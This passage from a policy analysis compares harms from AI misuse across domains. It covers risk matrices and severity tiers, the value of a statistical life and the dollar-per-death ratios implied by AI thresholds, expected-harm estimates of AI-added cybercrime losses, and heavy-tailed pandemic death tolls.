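B has the higher average level, although A kills five times as many people in expectation. The levels count powers of ten, so averaging them averages the exponents. A's average level of 3 corresponds to 1,000 deaths, the geometric mean of 10 and 100,000, but its expected death toll is fifty times higher. The error is largest for threats that are usually minor and occasionally enormous, probably including infectious disease.

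Even when the levels of an ordinal scale don't rise by powers of ten, their numbers only show their order. Relabeling the top level from 5 to 10 would preserve that order, but it would raise Threat A's average to 5.5 and move it ahead of Threat B, even though neither threat had changed.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix, which plots severity levels against likelihood levels, can give the same rating to very different risks and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. The British bands can produce such a reversal. Suppose one kind of accident has a 24% chance of happening within five years and would kill 190 people, while another has a 6% chance and would kill 210. Both fall in the 5–25% likelihood band, but based on deaths the first is at severity level 3 and the second at level 4. The matrix therefore rates the second risk higher,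 although its expected toll is about 13 deaths, compared with about 46 for the first.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe risks are less frequent. He showed that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cyberattacks and epidemics fit this pattern fairly well, since damaging cyberattacks happen every year and great pandemics happen a few times a century.

For the British matrix, officials assess malicious risks over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five. If a cyberattack and a natural pandemic each have a 10% chance in the register, the cyberattack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

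### The case for tiers

Governments still use tiers despite these problems, and for some purposes they are right to. An official who can't say whether a chemical attack would kill 300 people or 800 can still put it at level 4 with some confidence, whereas an exact estimate would be falsely precise. Tiers can also include harms with no natural unit, such as public outrage or damage to a country's alliances, and a minister can read a matrix quickly.

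Severity tiers suit emergency planning particularly well. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes how departments and local resilience forums use the national risk assessment to prepare response plans. The UK government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or contaminated land. Planners therefore need to know whether an event would overwhelm hospitals much more than whether it is ten or twelve times as bad as another.

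Analysts can avoid some of these problems by publishing the estimate behind each level, adding levels at the top, and reporting the probability of each level instead of a mean. Saeri and colleagues report probabilities, and their 21% probability is more informative than their mean of 3.49.

### Common hazard levels for AI

Several proposals would give AI a shared set of levels like those in older dangerous industries. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts to work towards a common standard for risk tiers, which each company now defines for itself. But the industries usually cited as models rank different things, and only some rank severity.

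Biosafety levels, from 1 to 4, specify the precautions a laboratory must take. A microbe's level depends partly on how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Two microbes handled at level 3 need similar containment, but one might kill far more people than the other. Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels in its original 2023 policy on biosafety levels. Because levels of this sort are designed to specify precautions, they can't also be used to measure how bad an accident would be.

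The US Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities are closer to a severity scale. They depend on how far serious consequences could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only near the source. Distance is a good guide to severity for a radioactive or chemical release but a poor one for cyberattacks, because malware can spread to computers worldwide and cause little harm.

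*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, matches responses to the character of the harm. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, it prioritizes prompt containment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to set capability thresholds in advance. This guidance is useful, but it doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would make two harms equally severe.

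The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which grades accidents after they happen, is the nearest thing the nuclear industry has to a common severity scale. It has seven levels, each meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and an event is rated at the highest level it reaches on any criterion. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7, although Japanese regulators estimated in 2011 that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl.

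## Converting between lives and money

AI thresholds and severity tiers only imply an exchange rate between lives and money, but US government agencies use an explicit one called the value of a statistical life. It is the total amount people seem willing to spend on small risk reductions that together would be expected to prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

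### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying on the job in a given year, and each earns $1,420 more than people in similar but safer jobs. Together they receive $14.2 million for risks that will kill, on average, one of them. The value of a statistical life is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

$1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million

Economists estimate the extra pay by comparing wages and fatality rates across many occupations, adjusting for education, experience and other influences on pay. The adjustment is difficult because dangerous jobs are often dirty or remote too, and part of the extra pay compensates for those conditions. Some workers also underestimate the danger, and others accept little extra pay for it because they have no better offer. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that people also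 weigh safety when they buy things, and economists can study what buyers pay for a safer car.

Researchers use surveys to ask people how much they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Surveys can cover dangers that no job involves, but the answers are hypothetical and people handle small probabilities badly. Many would pay about the same to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk as a 1 in 100,000 risk. If both answers are $100, the first implies a value of $1 million per life and the second $10 million.

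The $14.2 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks of death, before anyone knows who will die. It does not measure what a particular person is worth or what someone would accept in exchange for certain death, and it does not limit what to spend on rescuing a trapped miner.

The Department of Transportation still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and adjusts the result for changes in prices and real incomes. The value has risen by 56% since 2012, when it was $9.1 million. In 2008 it was $5.8 million, and analysts also had to repeat their calculations with $3.2 million and $8.4 million, according to a notice from FMCSA, the federal regulator of trucks and buses. Applying the same proportional margins to today's value would give a range of about $7.8 million to $20.6 million.

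### Ratios implied by the thresholds

Dividing the money figure in a two-part threshold by its number of people gives an implied value per person.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, top of "severe" | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
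| Saeri and colleagues, top of "substantial" | 99 casualties | $100 million | About $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

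The last figure is rough because OpenAI's wording is imprecise. If the economic damage is $200 billion, the figure is $100 million per person for 2,000 people but $22 million for 9,000. OpenAI may also change the wording, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

These ratios differ by a factor of 10,000, and probably no one chose them as prices. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion. Legislators later halved the number of people, which doubled the implied value per casualty from $10 million to $20 million. The UK register's ratio is about £1 million per death at the bottom of level 2 and about £10 million at the bottom of level 5.

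A rule can have two alternative thresholds without treating them as equivalent. A building code might require sprinklers in any building taller than five storeys or larger than 10,000 square metres, but that doesn't make one storey equivalent to 2,000 square metres. Similarly, a legislator might want to hear about any attack that kills at least 51 people or destroys at least $1 billion of property, and have no view on which is worse.

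The ratio still matters because biological events will usually qualify by deaths and cyber events by cost, so it affects how much harm each kind of event must do to count. At the official value, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $28.4 billion. If the Preparedness Framework's figures mean 2,000 people and $200 billion, a cyberattack that kills nobody has to do about seven times as much harm as an epidemic to count as severe. The Delphi scale used by Saeri and colleagues has the opposite bias. One million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, so a cyberattack counts as catastrophic at less than a hundredth of the harm that an epidemic needs. An expert who switched scales could therefore reverse the order of the two domains without changing any belief about them.

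SB 53 is much closer to the official value if the casualties are all deaths, since 51 deaths come to $724 million. But the law also counts serious injuries, which the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* values at about a tenth of a death each. On that basis, an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills none comes to about $76 million, yet it still passes the threshold.

A conversion also makes it possible to add deaths and property damage. The cyberattack with 45 deaths and $900 million of property damage falls below both of SB 53's thresholds, but at the official value of a life, its total harm is $1.5 billion, twice that of 51 deaths, which would qualify.

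### The break-even value

The outbreak described at the start kills 2,000 people and costs $1 billion, and the cyberattack kills 20 people and costs $30 billion. Let v be the value of preventing one death, in billions of dollars. The two events are equally bad when

2,000v + 1 = 20v + 30

which gives 1,980v = 29, or v = 0.01465. The break-even value is therefore about $14.6 million per death. Above it the outbreak is worse, and below it the cyberattack is.

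| Value per death | Outbreak | Cyberattack | Worse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.2 billion | $30.0 billion | Cyberattack |
| $10 million | $21.0 billion | $30.2 billion | Cyberattack |
| $14.2 million (official) | $29.4 billion | $30.3 billion | Cyberattack |
| $20 million | $41.0 billion | $30.4 billion | Outbreak |
| $100 million | $201.0 billion | $32.0 billion | Outbreak |

At the official value, the cyberattack is 3% worse than the outbreak. That margin is far too small to rely on, because the department once asked its analysts to test values up to 45% above and below its central value. It is therefore reasonable to treat the two events as about equally bad at the official value. Under the ratio in SB 53, the outbreak is clearly worse.

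Most pairs of events are easier to rank. If an epidemic kills 200,000 people and costs $1 trillion, it is worse than this cyberattack in both deaths and cost, so no value per death can reverse the order. If it kills 200,000 people and costs only $1 billion, the break-even value is about $145,000 per death, and few people in a rich country would defend a lower value. The choice of conversion rate decides the ranking only when one event kills more people, the other costs more, and the break-even value falls within the range that people dispute.

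### Years of life and health

The calculation treats every death alike and leaves out harm to survivors. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead, where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures the loss directly. It combines years lost to early death with years lived with illness or disability, the latter weighted by how bad the condition is.

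Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) suit chemical attacks, which leave many injured survivors. Suppose a release kills 20 people who each had 40 healthy years left, and leaves 500 survivors with lung damage that lowers their quality of life by 0.2 for 30 years. The victims lose 800 QALYs through death and 3,000 through injury, so counting only deaths would leave out most of the harm.

Counting years of life lost also makes the victims' ages matter. If $14.2 million is the value of 40 years of life, one year is worth $355,000. If an outbreak kills 2,000 people who each had nine years left, the deaths amount to $6.4 billion of harm, and the cyberattack is much worse. If the victims are young adults with 60 years left, the deaths amount to $42.6 billion, and the outbreak is worse.

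Many people think it is unfair to give less weight to an old person's death or to a year lived with a disability. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, then withdrew it in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* attributes the reversal to legal and fairness problems.

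### Deaths in poor and rich countries

People with less money can pay less to avoid a risk, so estimates of the value of a statistical life are lower in poorer countries. Many of these countries have no estimate of their own. Analysts then adapt one from elsewhere, as Wijnen, Dahdah and Pkhikidze (2025) explain in *The value of a statistical life in the context of road safety*. A common formula is

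V = V₀ × (Y / Y₀)^e

where V₀ is the value in the original country, Y and Y₀ are average incomes in the new and original countries, and e measures how strongly the value responds to income. Take a country with a twentieth of US income. If e is 1, the US figure becomes $710,000. If e is 1.5, it becomes about $159,000.

Moving the outbreak to that country, with e at 1, cuts its total from $29.4 billion to $2.4 billion, although the same number of people die. A local value makes sense for a government with a small budget choosing between a safer road and a clinic, because overspending on one leaves less for the other, but it's a poor measure of how bad an epidemic is. Large financial losses from cyberattacks occur mostly where there is the most money to lose, while an epidemic can kill people anywhere, so local values would systematically lower the position of biological events in a worldwide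 ranking.

Using one value for all deaths avoids this. The Department of Transportation already does so within the United States, applying the same $14.2 million to rich and poor travellers. For consistency, financial losses need adjusting too, because losing $1,000 can mean hunger for a poor household but is only an annoyance to a wealthy one.

### Transfers and destroyed value

When a thief steals $1 million, the thief gains what the victim loses, which economists call a transfer. When a turbine burns out, its owner loses its value and nobody gains it. A cost-benefit analysis normally counts only losses to society as a whole, so it leaves out transfers.

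This affects cyber totals much more than biological ones. In the central calculation by Anterola and colleagues, which uses illustrative assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year to cyber losses. About half of that comes from hijacked accounts and fraudulent business emails, where much of the loss is money transferred from victims to criminals.

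Suppose $10 billion of the cyberattack's $30 billion in losses is stolen money that the thieves keep. Excluding this money lowers the break-even value from $14.6 million to $9.6 million, and at the official value the outbreak becomes clearly worse than the cyberattack.

Leaving out the whole $10 billion may go too far. Few people think a criminal's gain makes up for a pensioner's lost savings, and stolen money can pay for further attacks or for a hostile state's weapons. Fear of theft also makes people spend more on security. SB 53 counts stolen money and defines property to include intangible property (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, AGORA's copy of the act). A theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, like the one from the exchange Bybit in 2025, would be large enough to pass the act's threshold even though it destroyed nothing. Analysts comparing a theft with an epidemic should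 at least report the transferred money separately.

### Economic losses that shorten lives

People who lose income may put off seeing a doctor, live in colder homes or drive older cars, and some of them will die earlier as a result. If one person died for every $100 million of lost income, a purely illustrative rate, the $30 billion cyberattack would cause 300 deaths in addition to the original 20, and the $1 billion outbreak would cause ten in addition to its original toll. The break-even value would rise to about $17.2 million.

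This adjustment can count the same harm twice. A family that loses $1,000 may give up a medical check-up it would have bought with the money, but the $1,000 already includes the value the family placed on the check-up. Adding the extra deaths makes more sense when people lose protection they did not choose to give up, as when falling tax revenue forces a public clinic to close. The adjustment also applies to epidemics, which can destroy a lot of income, so it doesn't always make the cyberattack more severe relative to an epidemic.

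### Very large losses

The value of a statistical life is estimated from very small risks of death. As the risk grows, so does the gap between what people would demand to accept it and what they could pay to avoid it. Most workers who accept $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 risk would want much more than $1.42 million for a 1 in 10 risk, although the ratio of money to risk is the same. Yet most couldn't raise $1.42 million to avoid that 1 in 10 risk.

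The same thing happens to whole countries. At $14.2 million each, the 840,000 deaths in the UK's pandemic scenario come to $11.9 trillion, about three times what the British economy produces in a year. Britain could not spend that much to prevent the pandemic, so the figure can't represent what the country is willing to pay. It works only as a score, and it rises in proportion to deaths even if a second half-million deaths would be worse than the first.

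The harm from a financial loss isn't proportional to its size either. A $30 billion loss spread across the US population is less than $100 per person. A loss a thousand times larger is about a year of the country's output, and would leave many people without food or medicine. Most people would call that more than a thousand times as bad. A fixed rate is therefore most useful for events with up to thousands of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in losses, and least reliable for the global catastrophes that Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent.

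### The objection to pricing lives

Many people object to converting lives into money because they believe lives have no price. Someone who buys a car without an extra airbag has accepted a small risk to save money, but has not agreed that a stranger may kill them if it saves other people enough money. The victims of an attack never accepted the risk, so a figure derived from voluntary choices may not be a legitimate way to value their lives. A single total also hides who bears the harm, because it adds a child's death to a shareholder's loss.

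The usual objection to leaving lives unconverted is that every threshold already implies a dollar value for them. Anterola and colleagues count biological harm in casualties because they regard the dollar value of a life as a "contestable conversion parameter". They compare biological harm with the casualty figure in SB 53 and cyber harm with its dollar figure. This avoids the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, but if the two comparisons are meant to represent equal harm, it implies the law's ratio of $20 million per casualty.

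Declining to put a dollar value on lives can also have the same effect as valuing them at zero. In January 2026, Feldscher reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Officials can still consider the deaths that a limit would prevent. But if the cost to industry is in dollars and the deaths are not, a comparison of costs and benefits can easily leave the deaths out.

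One way to avoid putting a price on life is to rank events by deaths first and use money only to break ties. An attack that kills 21 people and damages nothing would then rank as worse than one that kills 20 and destroys $30 billion worth of hospitals, homes and factories. Few people would accept that ranking, partly because $30 billion could save many more than one life.

The reply shows only that a threshold implies a rate of exchange between lives and money, not that anyone believes in that rate. Some philosophers also deny that any precise rate exists. Analysts can respect that view by publishing deaths and financial losses separately, along with the break-even value. Readers who know that the ranking changes at $14.6 million per death can then judge it without accepting anyone else's price for a life.

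## Expected harm as a common unit

A break-even value helps compare two events whose deaths and costs are known. But an AI company deciding whether to release a model has to compare events that may never happen, some much more likely than others. Several researchers therefore propose setting misuse thresholds by expected harm, which accounts for likelihood as well as severity. A regulator could then weigh a small rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic against a large rise in everyday fraud.

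### The case for counting likelihood

When Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, because the people who would misuse the model may not have access to it, or defences may have improved. A risk threshold also fixes the acceptable level of risk in advance, so staff can't decide afterwards that whatever level they found is acceptable, and it leaves companies free to look for cheaper or better safeguards.

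Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that AI causes. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

They also warn that a company that has to stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates, which is easy when each estimate comes from multiplying many uncertain numbers. If an attack has six stages and an analyst halves the probability of each, the estimated risk falls 64-fold, though no single figure looks outrageous. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate separate stages.

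Anterola and colleagues cite Koessler and colleagues as recommending expected harm for misuse thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues also allow thresholds that set a separate limit for each size of accident. Regulators use this second kind much more often when the harm is deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry's threshold is a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for one with 100 deaths. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but must be a hundred times less likely, so its permitted expected toll is a tenth as large. A single limit on expected harm can't be stricter for larger accidents in this way.

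### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out six steps for estimating how much harm an AI model would add.

1. Choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and method. Their cyber examples give 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set using past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
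3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose evidence about the AI model's abilities. They use benchmark scores, because benchmarks are cheap to run again on each new model.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts follow a version of the Delphi method, with a group discussion before they revise their answers.
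6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, which produces a range for the total.

The added harm per year is then

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N, P and h are again the yearly attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks the world in which attackers have the AI model, and 0 the world in which they don't.

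In the earlier example, 200 attempts a year with a 1% success rate and $50 million of damage per success gave $100 million of expected harm. Suppose AI raises the attempts to 250 and the success rate to 1.6%. Expected harm becomes 250 × 0.016 × $50 million = $200 million, so AI adds $100 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $25 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $60 million. The combined increase is larger than the $85 million sum because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts.

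Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad baseline figures by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but only one expert was tested. Step 5 is slow, since a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried language models in the role of experts. The models' estimates closely followed those of one of the two human groups.

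### A total for cyber

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They began with the estimate of about $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Lukosiute and her co-authors scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and added spending on security. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides the total into roughly $200 billion for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for defence. Surveys include losses that victims never report to the police, but the total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

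Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among ten routes of attack and estimated the amount that public access to the model would add to each. The table merges the four most sophisticated routes into two rows.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and hijacked accounts | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Basic malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
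| Fraudulent business emails | $85 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | $50 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Unknown software flaws and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
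| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The crimes in the first four rows, which are common and mostly low-skill, account for $49.65 billion of the added harm, or 73%. The attacks that most resemble a catastrophe add almost nothing to the total, because Anterola and colleagues assume that a model at this level gives little help to the states and elite groups able to carry them out.

The phishing estimate starts with 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 lost per success. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, causing 1.92 million more thefts and $19.2 billion more in losses. The estimate applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, so it assumes existing criminals gain nothing from AI. If they used the model too, and everyone in the first six rows succeeded at the new rates, the formula would give about $164 billion in added harm instead of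 $67.9 billion.

The 60% success rate for attacks on large firms comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied estimated probabilities for each phase of such an attack and got 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. The lower rate would cut the added harm in the two large-firm rows from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

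But the total doesn't depend much on the test. On the same assumptions, a model that completed the intrusion in two runs would add $55.9 billion, and one that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues want stronger safeguards once a model can complete the intrusion at all, though they acknowledge that their case for this threshold doesn't rest on the dollar figures. The harm estimate gives little reason to set the threshold there, since models on both sides add around $50 billion or more.

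### Who can use the model

The $67.9 billion figure is for a model that anyone can use over the internet. For other ways of releasing it, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm on each route by a number that represents how exposed the model is to attackers. This number is 1 for public access.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
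| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Staff of the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers is lowest for petty criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for state agencies, which can pose as legitimate businesses.

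A company can also use the multiplier to turn a harm limit into a target for safeguards. To bring expected harm down from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, it would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, and auditors could check whether it had. But Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers and cite no sources for them. Their result that vetting customers would be enough depends on those choices, and they describe it as something to audit rather than a final judgment.

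### Weak points in the cyber total

Anterola and colleagues are open about how much they assumed. They chose the figures for the ten routes to add up to $500 billion, so the dominance of low-skill crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding. The added harm is also proportional to the baseline, so the total for public access ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the baseline's 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also used single values instead of running the simulation in step 6.

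Anterola and colleagues compare the result with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to a single incident, whereas their $67.9 billion is a yearly sum over millions of incidents. A $10,000 phishing theft is far below the law's threshold, even if there are another 1.9 million like it. They use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point, and say that exceeding it doesn't mean an AI model has met the law's definition.

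They also set AI's benefit to defenders at zero. To test this assumption, they reduced the added harm from the four low-skill routes, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Reductions of 25%, 50% and 75% lower the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion, and removing all the added harm from these routes leaves $18.25 billion.

This check assumes that defenders can cancel only the harm that AI adds, but better fraud detection would also stop crimes that people commit without AI. If defensive AI prevented 14% of the original $500 billion, it would offset the whole $67.9 billion. Whether AI raises or lowers total cybercrime losses is therefore uncertain, because the $67.9 billion estimate includes only the losses AI adds, not those it prevents.

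Another problem is that a small percentage of a huge baseline is a large sum. If cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, anything that makes cybercriminals 0.2% more productive adds $1 billion. A contributor to the forum LessWrong asked in *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* whether such reasoning would justify banning meaningful improvements to software. Translation tools and faster laptops might well exceed a $1 billion limit. A limit on expected harm therefore makes sense only if whoever sets it also considers the benefits, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and allows higher limits for more beneficial activities.

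Still, a reader can make these objections, and recalculate the total, because Anterola and colleagues published their numbers.

### No total for biology

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they assign no value to the number of attempts or to the harm per success. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that their success rate can't be measured. Experts can estimate it, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

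Errors in cyber estimates are easier to find. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, the model needs review. One of their ransomware scenarios predicts an increase in attacks large enough for security firms to notice.

The absence of mass-casualty biological attacks puts an upper limit on their frequency. Suppose analysts count 50 years without one. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 6%. If such an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is between zero and 60,000 deaths a year. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per death, the expected harm is between zero and $852 billion a year. Even without the added risk from AI, biological attacks could therefore be a negligible problem or a larger one than all cybercrime.

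At $14.2 million per death, the cyber figure of $67.9 billion is equivalent to about 4,800 deaths. AI would add the same expected harm by raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by about half a percentage point, or of one that kills 20 million by about 1 in 4,200. Nobody can measure probabilities this small for an attack with no precedent, so the cyber total is not evidence that cyber is the larger risk.

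Instead of a total, Anterola and colleagues describe a trigger that evaluators could use once they have better evidence. The trigger would be a large relative rise, such as a doubling, in the chance that a biological attack succeeds, with the gains coming in the stages that need materials and practical skill. But under this trigger, a doubling from one in a million to two in a million would count the same as a doubling from 1% to 2%. Koessler and colleagues' comparison of heart attacks with shark attacks applies here too.

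### Other quantitative models

Most of the detailed modelling so far covers cyber risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine cyber scenarios, though human experts estimated AI's effect in only one. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines malware that spreads by itself and damages data. It concludes that such worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful exploits.

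Luca Righetti made a similar conditional estimate for bioterrorism in 2025. According to Murray and colleagues, his model estimates how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Such an estimate is useful even when nobody knows whether the condition holds, because evaluators can test people's abilities without waiting for an attack.

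Some cyber risks also have no precedent. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would black out about 100 million people for a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. Crime surveys provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is. Data on rare catastrophes are therefore scarce in both domains, and cyber looks better measured mainly because it also includes a lot of ordinary crime.

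*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art in risk modeling is, although the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use state-of-the-art methods. The paper notes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, while a general-purpose AI model can contribute to harm in too many ways to list.

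### What an average hides

Comparing expected harm across domains favours those with data. A company with a figure of $67.9 billion for cyber and none for biology may treat the missing figure as zero when it divides its safety budget, even though the figure is missing only for lack of evidence.

An average also does not show how the harm is spread over time. The added $67.9 billion of cyber harm would occur every year, mostly as small losses to many people and firms. A 1 in 4,200 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 20 million people has about the same expected harm at the official value of a life, but it would cause no harm in almost every year. A government might reasonably spend more to prevent the epidemic, since a society can absorb steady losses that would overwhelm it if they came all at once.

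Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five older industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable, rather than relying on averages alone.

Expected-harm models can report more than an average. Murray and colleagues designed theirs to support estimates such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum, and Halstead and Righetti asked experts for the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion. But the ranges Murray and colleagues collect describe experts' uncertainty about the average harm, not how much individual events vary around it. They concede that leaving out this variation probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause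 much of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

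## How pandemic deaths and cyber losses are distributed by size

Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme events separately, which requires knowing how much rarer a huge event is than an ordinary one. Historical records of epidemics, data thefts and terrorist attacks give some idea of this. In the records of epidemics and data thefts, a few events account for most of the harm, so the average past event is a poor guide to future harm.

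### The Pareto law

A distribution in which a few very large events make up much of the total has a heavy tail. The simplest example is the Pareto law, or power law, under which the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (L / x)^α

for any x above L, the smallest size the law covers. The tail exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2, multiplying x by ten makes the chance of exceeding it 100 times smaller. If α is 0.7, the chance becomes only five times smaller.

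The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Suppose α is 0.7 and L is 1,000 deaths. Events that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people are a fifth as common as events that kill 1,000 to 10,000, but ten times as large, so they contribute twice as much to the mean. Each later tenfold band contributes twice as much as the one before it, so the theoretical mean is infinite. If α is 1, every band contributes the same amount and the sum still has no limit. The mean is finite only if α is above 1.

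The average of any actual record is finite, but when α is 1 or less, it never settles on a fixed value as more events are added. Suppose 99 outbreaks have killed an average of 10,000 people each, and the hundredth kills 10 million. The average rises to about 110,000, which is 11 times what an analyst would have estimated from the first 99. People's heights don't behave this way, because nobody is tall enough to change the average of a hundred people by much.

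### Deaths in epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll is 4.9 million, but the median is 76,000. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39% of the total. Without it, the average drops to 3.0 million.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a Pareto-type curve to the deadliest third of these epidemics, those that killed more than about 200,000 people. Their estimate implies a tail exponent of 0.62, and so an infinite mean, though they acknowledge that a finite mean is within the margin of error. They conclude that it is a mistake to compare deaths from infectious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which never rise a thousandfold from one year to the next. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*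 that exponential growth can produce such a heavy tail even when growth rates vary only modestly. For example, an outbreak that doubles 23 times instead of 20 ends up eight times as large.

Death counts for old pandemics are very uncertain. Estimates for the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century range from 25 million to 100 million. To test whether such errors affect their results, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of their data in which each death toll varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 that each left out one to seven epidemics. The mean still appeared infinite every time. But 20% is much less than the uncertainty about Justinian's plague, and leaving out known epidemics can't correct for unknown ones.

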